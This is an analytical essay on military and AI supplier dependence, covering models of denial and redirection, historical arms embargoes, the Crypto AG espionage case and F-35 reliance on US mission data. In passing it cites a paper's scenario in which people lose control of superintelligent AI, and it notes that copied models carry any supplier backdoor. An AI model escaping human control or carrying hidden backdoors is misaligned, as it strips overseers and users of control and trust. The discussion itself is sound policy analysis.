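Slow denial also gives the buyer time to find replacements. If the buyer adds one unit of its own each month during the 10% decay, its total never falls below about 67, and it stays ahead of the rival. After an instant cut-off, the same buyer would need 25 months to match the rival. The speed of a cut-off can therefore matter more than the number of units it eventually affects.

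Now suppose two suppliers provide 30 units each. If one withdraws, the buyer still has 70 and wins, so neither is pivotal alone. If each has a 10% chance of withdrawing and they decide independently, the chance of losing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. The chance returns to 10% if one government makes the decision for both companies. If the companies decide independently but there is also a 5% chance that a government orders both to stop, the buyer falls short about 6% of the time.

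Splitting the order can also leave a buyer with little strength to spare less safe than if it relied on one equally reliable supplier. Against a rival with 75 units, the buyer loses if either of its two suppliers withdraws, and the chance that at least one does is 19%.

Redirecting a unit shifts the balance by two, because the buyer loses one and the rival gains one. The supplier would have to stop more than 35 units to change the result, but could do it by redirecting 18. A buyer with 70 units of its own and 30 from the supplier would still win after denial, with 70 against 65, but would lose after redirection, with 70 against 95. But in the original case, denial is enough for the rival to win, and redirection would only widen the margin.

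If five buyers are in this position, one supplier can block the use of 300 units it does not own, which may be more than its own country's army has. It cannot send those units anywhere, but it can decide whether five governments are able to fight. The supplier has more power if it also sells to the rival. If 30 of the rival's 65 units come from the same company, the supplier can decide which side wins. If it tries to be neutral by cutting off both, the buyer wins by 40 to 35.

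Much of this depends on the rule that the side with the larger total force always wins. If each side's chance of victory instead equals its share of all the force in the war, denial lowers the buyer's chance from 61% to 38%, and redirection lowers it to 24%. No supplier is then pivotal in the strict sense, and redirection gives the supplier additional power even when denial alone would turn the odds against the buyer.

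The calculation also assumes that the buyer's own 40 units fight equally well without the other 60. If those 40 rely on the supplier's software to find targets, an instant cut-off removes more than 60 units' worth of fighting strength. The calculation also keeps the rival's strength fixed, although a rival that learned of a cut-off might attack that week. The 10% chance of withdrawal is probably the least realistic number, because a supplier's government is most likely to withdraw during a war that it opposes. A buyer planning for such a war would need a much higher figure, and one planning to defend both countries against a shared enemy would need a lower one.

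### The Vassal's Wager

In the worked example, the supplier can take back only what it provided. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers a future in which one country's AI could overpower every other country. It assumes that governments find no way to jointly prevent dangerous AI development. In its main scenario, AI takes over most AI research, so the leading country's AI improves fastest and its lead keeps growing.

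Under these assumptions, the superpowers race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the paper, the race would end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can, or people lose control of the AI.

Middle powers, countries too weak to win the race to superintelligence or stop it alone, can ally with one superpower and hope it wins. The paper calls this the *Vassal's Wager*. It succeeds only if the patron gets there first, keeps control of the superintelligence, avoids a devastating war, and then respects its ally's sovereignty even though nothing forces it to. If each of these had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 41%.

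Low odds of success don't by themselves make betting on a patron a mistake, because a neutral country would also suffer from a great-power war or uncontrolled AI, and would also have to live with whoever won. Unlike a neutral country, though, an ally gives up some freedom to act in the meantime, and it gives up more if it has built its army around the patron's AI than if it has only signed a treaty.

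The paper concludes that vassals would have "absolutely no recourse" against a superpower with superintelligence. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that superintelligence gives overwhelming military power. The argument depends mostly on the leader's lead continuing to grow, which might not happen. A rival could steal the leader's methods, or a bottleneck such as electricity could slow everybody down. The paper treats slower progress separately, without a detailed forecast, and describes a milder danger in that case. Companies based in the superpowers could automate large parts of middle powers' economies and so deprive those countries of diplomatic leverage. This danger is easier to apply to today's buyers because it doesn't require superintelligence.

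Existing alliances are less one-sided than the word "vassal" implies. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as dependent on American technology but also a valued partner, because its investments help reinforce American dominance. It thinks siding with one superpower can be the most rational choice for a state under acute threat, because the state gets advanced technology quickly without paying the full cost of developing it. But the state has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

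### Measuring AI sovereignty

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) start from three assumptions. The first is that all AI can be treated as one broad capability, which they call agentic AI because it can pursue complex goals on its own. The second is that this capability becomes an instrument of national power over which states compete. The third is that states may then use diplomatic, economic and military means to control each other's access to it. They say that all three assumptions are open to valid debate but set that debate aside.

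The model is a causal loop diagram, which shows how changes in some quantities raise or lower others. It starts with a cabinet of AI chips, which needs electricity and cooling water. Cabinets fill data centres, which together provide a nation's computing power. Growing demand causes shortages that the government invests to relieve, but building power stations and training engineers takes years. A country with plenty of chips may therefore be unable to expand its computing power because it lacks electricity. Foreign models, equipment and workers let a country grow beyond its domestic limits. An adversary can try to reverse that growth by attacking any resource the country is short of.

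Much of this is plausible, but it is still a set of hypotheses. The diagram has no equations to show how large any effect is, and the accompanying growth curves are sketches of what Clancy and Naugle expect. They plan to build a numerical simulation next. The model also leaves out tampering with training data and other threats to the security of AI systems, so it is of little use for understanding redirection.

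Clancy and Naugle compare foreign AI to foreign combat aircraft. They argue that a nation that buys aircraft it cannot design and build will always rely on a foreign partner, and that one that borrows another country's carriers or airfields may lose access to them. They propose measuring sovereignty with two fractions, the shares of a nation's AI computing power and of its advanced models that come from sovereign sources.

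If the 40 and 60 units in the worked example were computing power, the buyer's sovereignty score would be 0.4 whether it had one supplier or two, although the chance of a disastrous withdrawal might be 10% with one and 1% with two. The score would also be the same whether a cut-off took effect overnight or over a year. The fraction for models has a similar problem, because it counts a downloaded open-weight model as foreign even though nobody can withdraw it. The scores could still be useful for following one country over time, as long as nobody reads them as the probability of being cut off.

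The model does highlight the danger that a supplier's enemies can cut off a service too, which bargaining theories tend to overlook. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. A buyer may host its AI at home partly to be safer from a foreign government's orders, but an American company's data centre can become a target when the United States is at war.

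### What the supplier needs from the buyer

Suppliers also depend on the countries they supply. In an essay on middle powers, Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China. Allies provide chips and chipmaking equipment, and they support American foreign policy diplomatically and militarily. They are also customers, and the more they use American AI, the more its makers lose by cutting them off. This last point applies better to the companies than to the US government, which accepted in June that Anthropic would bear such losses.

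The two sides' threats also work at different speeds. The United States can cut off a hosted model within a day, whereas a Dutch refusal to export chip-making machines would take months or years to hurt American data centres. The Dutch threat might deter a long campaign of pressure, but it would not help an army whose drones had just stopped working.

Denying access to military bases is a faster counter-threat. A host government can refuse permission for flights the same day it loses a service. Clancy and Naugle's warning about borrowed airfields also applies to suppliers, because a superpower that fights far from home depends on other countries' runways. Not every buyer hosts a base that the supplier needs, and a buyer that does may be reluctant to expel troops who help defend its territory.

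Forethought proposes a more drastic way to keep pace with the threat. At a later stage of AI development, allies would insist on kill switches for data centres in the United States, to use if Washington broke a promise of access. This would hold the United States to a deal it might otherwise abandon once it had superintelligence. But the United States would have to give foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable infrastructure, and a false alarm could start a conflict between allies. The proposal is most useful for showing how hard it is to make a supplier's promise binding.

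A buyer can also threaten to go elsewhere. Forethought thinks China is the only realistic alternative source of the most advanced AI, and that this option gives allies leverage only if Washington believes they would take it. It concedes that selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States is far outside what governments would now consider. Switching would be even harder for armed forces, because they would have to retrain their people and connect new systems to old weapons. A democracy allied with Washington would also have more reason to fear observation and redirection by Beijing than by Washington.

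A supplier loses some of its power by using it. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips, according to Farrell and Newman. They expect more states to build alternatives as the holders of hubs exploit them more often. They see allies as the greatest risk to American network power, because allies already control some important hubs or could credibly build their own. In the worked example, a supplier that cuts off one of its five buyers warns the other four. If each of them starts adding its own units, the veto over the remaining 240 loses value every month. When a dispute is too small to justify that loss, the buyer has some reason to think the threat is a bluff. Statistical tests of past arms sales can partly check how often such threats work.

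How long the mutual dependence will last is uncertain. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding supplies, but expects the superpowers to develop their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Forethought likewise tells middle powers that their leverage shrinks the longer they wait. Both assume very rapid AI progress, in which the leader soon stops needing other countries. If progress is slower, or the new factories fall behind schedule, the supplier will need its allies' chips, airfields and purchases for much longer.

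## The record of arms supply as leverage

Governments were withholding weapons from dependent buyers long before weapons contained much software, and four cases are detailed enough to compare. France stopped deliveries to Israel just before the war of June 1967. The US Congress cut off arms to Turkey in February 1975, after Turkish troops invaded Cyprus. The United States embargoed Iran after the 1979 revolution, and in 1990 it stopped supplying F-16 fighters to Pakistan because of the country's nuclear weapons programme.

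| Buyer and supplier | What the supplier withheld | Loss of capability | Change of policy | What the buyer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, from France | 50 Mirage fighters; from 1969 spare parts too | No clear fall | None | Copied the Mirage and bought American aircraft |
| Turkey, from the US | All military sales and aid, including 24 F-4E fighters | Officials forecast an ineffective air force in about six months | None over Cyprus | Shut US intelligence sites but kept US weapons |
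| Iran, from the US | Spare parts and technical support | Estimates for 1984 range from 10 to 40 working F-14s | No lasting change | Smuggled parts and made its own |
| Pakistan, from the US | 28 or more F-16s | The fleet stopped growing | Refused a nuclear cap | Looked elsewhere, then bought more F-16s |

### What the suppliers withheld

Israel flew mostly French combat aircraft in 1967 and had 50 more Mirages on order. President Charles de Gaulle blocked their delivery but let spare parts through until January 1969, when he made the embargo total after an Israeli raid on Beirut airport.

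In February 1975, US analysts estimated that over 90% of Turkey's military equipment was American, including about 85% of its aircraft (*Interagency Intelligence Memorandum*, Office of the Historian). Turkey had received only 16 of the 40 F-4E fighters it had bought, but it kept paying instalments, interest and storage fees for the other 24.

US officials had interrupted military supplies to Turkey twice before Congress did. According to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, the US ambassador suspended $20 million of spare parts in 1974 because Turkey had resumed growing opium poppies. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, ordered the deliveries to restart. When Turkish troops landed on Cyprus that July, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, briefly halted shipments to both Turkey and Greece.

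Kissinger opposed a formal cut-off but did not want the weapons delivered either. He asked for unannounced "technical delays", and a day later he said of the aid to Greece, "We'll blame it on administrative delays or something like that." Gupta's fear of a deniable slowdown in AI services therefore has a precedent in the supply of older weapons, and the targets were two US allies.

Iran had already received nearly all its F-14s, so the embargo mostly affected their upkeep. According to Trench Art, the shah ordered 80 of them in 1974, with 284 long-range Phoenix missiles, for $2 billion, and 79 arrived before the revolution. Accounts differ on the number of F-16s in Pakistan's case. Arms Control Today reported that Washington stopped a shipment of 28, while FAS's *F-16 Fighting Falcon* lists 71 on order. The larger number probably covers the whole order and the smaller one the aircraft that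 were ready to deliver.

### How quickly the weapons stopped working

None of the four air forces stopped flying when its supplier cut it off. Israel won the 1967 war with the French aircraft it already had. By FAS's count, Pakistan still had 32 of its original 40 F-16s in service some years into the embargo.

American officials expected Turkey to decline much faster. The February 1975 memorandum forecast a serious effect on the air force in about three months if Turkey could not get parts elsewhere. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the air force would cease to be effective in about six months and the navy would deteriorate badly in nine. The army could keep units running for up to a year, but only by sacrificing capability. The officials who presented these forecasts to Congress wanted the embargo lifted. Congress eased it after eight months, so the longer forecasts were never fully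 tested. A three-week interruption in December 1974 had already made the Turks run down their stocks, reschedule maintenance and strip some equipment to repair other equipment.

Fighting would have used up the parts much sooner. Senior Turkish officers reportedly believed that their forces would run short after seven to ten days of war with Greece. An embargo that a buyer with small stocks could withstand for months in peacetime can therefore make it lose a short war.

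Iran did have to fight, and estimates of how many of its F-14s remained operational differ widely. A 1984 CIA report, described in The Space Review, put the F-14s' readiness at 40% when Iraq invaded in September 1980. By the time of the report, Iran had lost six of its 76 F-14s in combat, and the CIA considered only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 operational. Air & Space's *Persian Cats* gives 40 operational aircraft in 1984 and 25 in 1986. Iran flew 25 over Tehran in February 1985, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's estimate, although an aircraft can fly in a parade without a working radar or missiles.

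The embargo explains only part of the Iranian air force's decline. Air & Space attributes the decline to intensive flying and a lack of qualified maintenance staff, and rejects the common view that Iran ran out of parts. The CIA noted that the new regime distrusted its own air force. The revolution drove out foreign technicians and alienated pilots, which would have grounded many of these aircraft even if the parts had kept coming.

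### Whether the buyers gave way

Israel attacked Egypt within days of de Gaulle's announcement. Pakistan turned down a 1994 American offer to release F-16s in exchange for a verifiable cap on its production of nuclear material, and it tested nuclear weapons four years later. Turkey refused to make any concession over Cyprus and rejected a proposal to let Greek refugees return to the territory it held.

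Turkey also had leverage, because it hosted American intelligence sites. In July 1975, after the House of Representatives voted to keep the embargo, the Turkish government suspended American operations at four major sites. The United States lost over 80% of the information it had been getting from sites in Turkey, and with it about 15% of all its information on Soviet missile tests. In October the House voted 237 to 176 to ease the embargo, after enough members had concluded that it would not change the Turkish government's position. Schlesinger complained that the Turks had learned "their blackmail power over U.S. facilities". Congress ended the embargo in 1978, while Turkish troops were still in Cyprus.

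The effect of arms leverage on Iran is harder to judge. Iran released the American embassy hostages in January 1981, but the bargaining was more about frozen Iranian assets than weapons. In 1985 and 1986, instead of withholding arms, the Reagan administration secretly supplied Iran with anti-tank missiles and air-defence parts, hoping to free Americans held in Lebanon. Kidnappers released three hostages but seized three more Americans.

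An earlier American threat had worked on Turkey. In June 1964 President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that the United States could not agree to the use of American-supplied equipment for an intervention in Cyprus. Turkey called off the intervention. Johnson had also questioned whether NATO would defend Turkey if the Soviet Union became involved, so it is impossible to tell how much the weapons mattered. The letter caused lasting anger in Turkey, which invaded Cyprus with American equipment ten years later.

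An embargo can weaken the buyer even if it doesn't change the buyer's policy. Iran fought Iraq for eight years with a fraction of the air force that the shah had bought.

### What the buyers did next

Israel came closest to replacing its supplier. It built its own version of the Mirage, the Nesher, using engine drawings that a Swiss engineer had sold to Israeli agents. Accounts conflict over how much else it copied and how much help it quietly received from Dassault, the French manufacturer. It also bought American Phantoms. Its next fighter, the Kfir, was also built in Israel but used an American engine, so Israel needed American permission to export it. President Jimmy Carter blocked a sale to Ecuador in 1977.

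Turkey found few alternatives to American arms. American analysts judged in 1975 that no combination of sources could maintain its forces at their current strength in the near future, and that re-equipping them would take several years. Some parts made in Europe were no help, because European firms made them under American licences. In May 1978, analysts still saw no viable alternative to Western, and particularly American, arms (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*). Turkey began to build its own arms industry, and founded the military electronics company Aselsan in 1975. But GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, warned in 1982 that most spare parts for Turkey's ageing equipment would no longer be available from the United States by the mid-1980s. Four decades later, Turkey was again asking for F-16s, and members of both parties in Congress had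 reservations (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

Iran could no longer buy from its supplier, so it smuggled parts and set up programmes to make them at home. In 2019, forty years into the embargo, it still operated around 24 F-14s, according to The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019). Israeli strikes in March 2026 may have destroyed the last of them, though Michigan Public (2026) reported that this was unconfirmed.

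Pakistan tried to buy French Mirage 2000s and Swedish Gripens, but the French aircraft cost too much and Sweden gave in to American pressure, according to The Express Tribune's *Note to US*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Combat Aircraft Delivered to Pakistan* (2006) records that the United States delivered two F-16s in December 2005, the first since 1990. Pakistan then ordered 18 new ones for $1.4 billion and upgrades to its older aircraft for $1.3 billion, according to CENTCOM. The Express Tribune warned that this would bring more American officials to Pakistani air bases to keep the technology from China. Pakistan had kept its nuclear programme, but its air force went back to the supplier that had cut it off and accepted closer supervision.

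### Crypto AG

An embargo is public, so the buyer knows it has been cut off. A supplier that wants to spy on its customers has a strong reason to keep selling to them. American and German intelligence did this for decades through Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines.

The company made machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. Its founder was Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor whose portable cipher machine American troops had used in the Second World War. From the early 1950s Hagelin had an understanding with American codebreakers that he would sell his best models only to countries Washington approved and weaker ones to everyone else. In the 1960s the US National Security Agency began designing the inner workings of the company's electronic machines.

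DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts a secret agreement that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, made in Munich in 1970. The two agencies bought the encryption company Crypto AG, and each held half the shares from 12 June 1970, according to Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists who exposed the operation. The German company Siemens, the American company Motorola and a law firm in Liechtenstein also had roles in the operation. The BND later pulled out, and the CIA was the sole owner from 30 June 1994. A customer who checked Crypto AG's nationality would have found a firm in neutral Switzerland, which was a large part of its appeal.

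The owners controlled the machines' algorithm, the mathematical procedure that scrambles the text, so they did not need to hide a transmitter inside. A rigged algorithm produced output that looked random to a customer but contained regularities that the agencies' codebreakers knew how to exploit. Two embassies could still exchange messages that most outsiders could not read. The agencies had to intercept those messages, but could then decipher them far more easily than the customer believed.

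About 120 countries bought Crypto AG's encryption machines between the Second World War and the start of this century, according to Daily Sabah (2020). In the 1980s the machines supplied roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed. Spyscape quotes Crypto Museum's figure of 19,000 deciphered Iranian messages in 1988, or 80 to 90% of Iran's total traffic. Spyscape also lists Pakistan and Turkey as targets, so Washington may have been reading the messages of all three governments while it withheld their aircraft. Several other targets on the list, including Belgium, Italy and Greece, were NATO allies.

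Some customers and employees became suspicious. In the 1970s the company dismissed an engineer who had apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines. Argentina suspected its equipment after the Falklands War of 1982, but kept buying after a company representative reassured it. Iran jailed a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, for nine months in 1992, although he knew nothing about the ownership. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines. The arrangement became public only in February 2020, when *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described a classified CIA history that the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF had obtained.

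Crypto AG is the clearest documented case of governments paying for security equipment that served someone else. It is strong evidence that a supplier can observe its customers for decades, allies as well as rivals, without most of them finding out. The published history concerns reading messages, and no account has emerged of the owners using the machines to alter a customer's orders or forge new ones, so the case is not evidence of redirection. The owners also had a good reason not to try, because a false order that lost a battle would have led to an investigation and might have ended the operation.

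### Statistical studies of arms and compliance

Four embargoes are too few to show how often leverage works, and historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. *Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) covers 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms transfers to make a recipient comply. Sislin used logit analysis to estimate how each of sixteen factors changed the odds of success. These included features of the recipient, its relationship with the United States and the attempt itself. This method can identify the conditions that favour compliance, but only among attempts that left a record.

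Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, studied the whole aid relationship. They measured cooperation with events data, which score reported acts between governments by how friendly or hostile they are. They also controlled for how similar the two countries' preferences were, because a government that acts on views it already shares with Washington is not complying. With limited exceptions, more military aid was associated with significantly less cooperation.

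*Bang for the Buck?*, an earlier version by two of the same researchers, Tessman and Sullivan, covers 1990 to 2004 and calls this pattern *reverse leverage*. A recipient that the United States badly needs can take the aid and still act as it chooses. Cooperation was also likely to lead to less aid afterwards, whereas a government using aid as a reward would have given more. Turkey's behaviour in 1975 fits the idea, since the intelligence sites gave it leverage over its supplier.

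The result could also arise because Washington sends the most aid to governments that are hard to work with. Tessman and Sullivan tried to account for this with Heckman selection models, which first estimate which countries receive aid and then correct the estimated effect for that selection. The correction is only as good as the first estimate, which is hard to get right because the motives for military aid are often secret.

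Newer work confirms the pattern but disputes the reason for it. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) explains the finding that recipients of more conditional military aid cooperate less on security by treating counterterrorism assistance as insurance. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* argues that such aid can backfire when the recipient has a more pressing strategic priority, such as a rival state. Pakistan, given its rivalry with India, is an obvious candidate. All this evidence concerns aid, however, and a state that might lose a grant is in a different position from one that pays for its weapons and fears losing its supply during a war.

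The hardest problem is that leverage leaves no record when it works without an open threat. Suppose 100 buyers disagree with their supplier. Sixty give in before anyone mentions weapons, because they foresee the risk of losing supplies. The supplier openly threatens the other 40, and ten of them give in. A researcher who counts only open threats will find a success rate of 25%, although 70 of the 100 buyers gave in. Counting all 70 as successes would also be wrong, since some of the 60 might have given in anyway.

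The buyers in the data are also unusually determined, because a government that defies its main arms supplier has usually considered its dependence and decided that the issue matters more. Turkey's defiance over Cyprus and Pakistan's over nuclear weapons both look like examples. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, examined this kind of selection in military crises, where states consider what they already know about an opponent before they challenge it. The known cut-offs are therefore a biased sample, and they probably make arms leverage look weaker than it is.

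A supplier can influence a client without making demands. Krause's *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships* (1991) distinguishes the bargaining power that most studies try to measure from structural and hegemonic power, which shape a client's options and its ideas about what it needs. For example, an army that follows its supplier's methods of training, planning and procurement for thirty years may never want anything the supplier would refuse.

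### How AI systems differ from older arms

An aircraft of the 1970s was complete when it left the factory. Iran could keep an F-14 as it had arrived, and the aircraft became obsolete only as Iran's enemies improved. AI software varies widely in how long it stays useful without updates. A model that summarises documents may last for years, but a drone's recognition software may need retraining whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

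The suppliers in the four embargoes also had no remote access to what they had delivered. American law limited Turkey's use of the weapons it received to self-defence, but nothing in a tank could enforce that limit, and Turkey took the tanks to Cyprus. An AI supplier could enforce such a limit through the software. The operator of a hosted model can also observe its customers more easily than the owners of Crypto AG could, because it doesn't have to intercept and decipher their messages.

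Remote access also lets a supplier cut off a buyer without warning. Congress argued about Turkey for months before the embargo took effect, and US analysts still found no sign that the Turks had made contingency plans. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 took effect on the day it arrived. Turkey also had months to bargain over its intelligence sites, and a buyer cut off in mid-battle would not have that time.

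A buyer's ability to make its own repairs depends on what it holds. Iran could strip one F-14 to fix another and smuggle in the missing parts. A buyer of a hosted model has no copy of the model to work on, and the supplier can close the account of any intermediary it identifies. A buyer that holds the model weights is much better off than Iran was, because it can copy the file at almost no cost and retrain the model on its own data. The file never wears out, though the chips that run it do.

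Making a successor to a model is far harder than copying it, because the buyer may lack the necessary training data, computing power and engineers. Israel needed stolen drawings, an aircraft industry and several years to turn the Mirage into an aircraft of its own, and its engineers had to work through the design part by part. A buyer can copy a model without understanding it, but every copy would include any backdoor the supplier had placed in the original.

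## Weapons in service that need the supplier's software and data

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Its buyers depend on the supplier more than buyers of 1970s aircraft did, but less than users of a hosted AI model do. They keep the aircraft on their own bases and fly it with their own pilots, but they need a steady supply of data, software and parts from a programme that the US government runs. The aircraft's computers combine readings from many sensors and compare them with stored descriptions of enemy equipment, so the pilot depends on whoever wrote those descriptions.

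### How mission data reach the aircraft

Programmers write an F-35's mission data file for a particular area. They test a draft in a laboratory that contains the aircraft's real electronic warfare equipment. Simulators feed this equipment the signals of enemy radars while staff watch what the pilot would see on the cockpit screen. According to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, the air force then loads the file, the aircraft's sensors collect new information in flight, and the pilots tell the programmers how well the file worked.

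Mission-planning software also uses the data to work out a route into enemy territory, based on the positions of air defences, the aircraft's stealth and the range of its weapons. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) reports that an F-35 without this package is easier to detect and shoot down.

Foreign buyers' files come from laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. American policy requires the work to take place in the United States, and buyers may not run their own tests outside the continental US. American security rules also reserve certain tasks for US citizens. The buyers pay the whole cost. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, a US Air Force page about the unit that ran the laboratories until 2026, gives their staffing:

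| Laboratory | Buyers it serves | Buyers' own staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACURL | Australia, Canada, UK | 60 | 30 |
| NIRL | Norway, Italy | 15 | 35 |
| XRL | All other foreign operators | None listed | 40 |

In May 2026 the Air Force gave this work to a new unit, the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026). Mid Bay News's *Why Eglin’s New Warfare Squadron Matters Worldwide* (2026) reports that some countries still embed their own people, while others receive finished files.

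British and Australian programmers know what is in their files because they write them, but they do so on an American base, and Washington could send them home. A country that receives finished files has no such team to bring home. Italy sent its first person to Eglin in 2017, built up a team of eight and eventually finished a file of its own. The team's leader told Aronson that this would have taken much longer without American help.

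The customer would also find it harder to notice an omission. If the file leaves out a radar, the pilot gets no warning of it, and a supplier has the most reason to leave out its own radars. This would be a quiet form of denial. A file that deliberately described a danger as harmless would be closer to redirection, since it could lead a pilot into a trap. No public evidence suggests that the United States has done either to an F-35 customer.

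### The logistics network and the parts

Mission data pass through a computer network called ALIS, which its successor, ODIN, is gradually replacing. Engineers use the same network to see when an aircraft needs maintenance and to obtain parts. After a flight, intelligence from the aircraft's sensors also passes through it for analysis. The system therefore collects information about its users as part of its normal operation, and several countries have paid for firewalls to keep some of their data from going back to the United States.

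*The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, states that the US government owns all F-35 spares, spare engines and support equipment, including those stored at RAF Marham, the main British F-35 base. Britain takes ownership of a part only when an engineer fits it to a British aircraft. In a dispute, British engineers could still reach the parts at Marham, but using them against the US government's wishes would mean taking American property.

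The US government does not control everything either, so a foreign buyer that got all it wanted from Washington would still need Lockheed Martin. The company kept many of the technical data rights, which cover the information others would need to repair the F-35. Losey's *Allvin* (2025) reports that US Air Force officials regret this because it has slowed repairs, and that they promised not to repeat the mistake with the next fighter, the F-47. American maintainers cannot repair some serious corrosion without the contractor's help, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) by GAO, the congressional auditor.

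### What happens when support stops

Nobody has cut off a working F-35 fleet from support, so any account of the effects is a forecast. Even with full support, the aircraft are often unavailable. GAO found that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67% in 2021. They could fly all of their missions 25% of the time. In 2024, British F-35s reached about half of the Ministry of Defence's target for being able to fly at least one mission, and a third of its target for being able to fly all of them. The National Audit Office blames a shortage of British engineers as well as the worldwide shortage of parts, so the British shortfall is not due entirely to dependence on the United States.

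After a cut-off, a fleet would first stop receiving new mission data, and the files it already had would gradually go out of date. Parts would run out at different times. Engineers could strip some aircraft for parts to keep others flying, but many electronic components come in sealed boxes that only designated facilities may open, and repairing the stealth coating takes special equipment. Smuggling kept some of Iran's F-14s flying, but Trevithick and Rogoway think it would be extremely difficult for an aircraft this complex and closely guarded.

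They expect the fleet to become unusable "quickly" but don't say how many weeks or months that would take, and it can't be determined from the public evidence. As with Turkey's stocks in 1975, much would depend on how much the aircraft flew. The British F-35 fleet flew an average of 259 hours a month in 2024, or seven or eight hours per aircraft. A stock of parts that lasted five months at that rate would last one month if the aircraft flew five times as much in a war.

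Losing software upgrades seems to matter less in the short run. The Pentagon's testing office found that the F-35 programme delivered no new combat capability in 2025, and that the latest upgrade was mostly unusable for much of that year. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reports that American F-35s still flew missions over Iran in 2026, on older software. So an F-35 force can go at least a year without better software and still fight, if it gets parts and mission data.

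A supplier could also harm a customer without cutting it off, by moving it down the queue for scarce spare parts. When Britain sent F-35s to sea in April 2025, its fleet was given higher priority for spares and met its target for aircraft able to fly at least one mission, which it had missed in every month of 2024. Extra engineers and spares packs also helped. A country that lost priority would struggle to prove that anything other than the usual shortage was to blame. This would be even harder because, as GAO found, the Pentagon cannot account for all the spare parts it owns.

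### The kill-switch dispute

In early March 2025, after the United States cut off aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain revived an old claim that Washington could remotely disable European F-35s. The Belgian chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, replied on 5 March, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin then sent both statements to journalists. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch" (Dazio and Copp, 2025, *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim*).

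All four had an interest in the aircraft's reputation, two as sellers and two as customers. Vansina's answer was also narrower than the others, since a buyer may see no sign of a well-hidden switch. The Swiss had not yet received any of their aircraft. Still, Trevithick and Rogoway, who are critical of the programme, found no evidence of a switch either. They add that disabling jets through ALIS, if possible, would breach the contracts and could endanger the rest of the world's F-35s.

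The Swiss claim to full independence is much weaker than the denial that a switch exists. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, accepts that there is no switch but thinks Washington could "ultimately render a fleet non-viable" by withholding parts, software, mission data and maintenance. Trevithick and Rogoway reach the same conclusion. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional defence specialist, told Dazio and Copp that just delaying updates could leave a fleet inoperable. The experience over Iran makes Wheeler's claim doubtful for software upgrades, but not for mission data.

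Bronk also argues, in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, that Europe's dependence on American forces is a larger problem than the F-35. Nearly every European member of NATO relies on those forces to destroy Russian air defences, run command networks and resupply munitions. If Washington were actively stopping a European ally from defending itself against Russia, losing this support would harm that ally far more than having its jets grounded.

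This argument is convincing about a Russian invasion, but allies can also fall out over smaller matters. When Turkey landed troops on Cyprus in 1974, it needed no American help beyond the weapons it already had. An F-35 operator in a similar quarrel might not be able to rely on its aircraft. The supplier could also be the adversary. Bronk himself notes that President Trump repeatedly refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, which flies F-35s.

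### What different buyers negotiated

Britain paid $2 billion to join the programme in 2001 and received a quarter of the votes on design and development decisions. The United States also agreed, in an annex to a 2006 memorandum, that Britain could decide where and how to use its aircraft. The Ministry of Defence calls this "freedom of action" and planned five facilities to support it. Four are working, but one of those is the laboratory in Florida. To save money, Britain has delayed the fifth, which would check that the aircraft are still stealthy, until the 2030s.

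The annex does not help with British missiles. Britain wants to fit two of its own, the Meteor and the Spear 3, to the F-35. It needed both by the end of 2024 but now expects them to be in full service in the early 2030s. The National Audit Office blames the British side for much of the delay, but the F-35 programme office also gave Meteor a low priority and controls the test aircraft and laboratories. India has a similar but more formal problem, because it needs French permission to put its own weapons on its Rafales.

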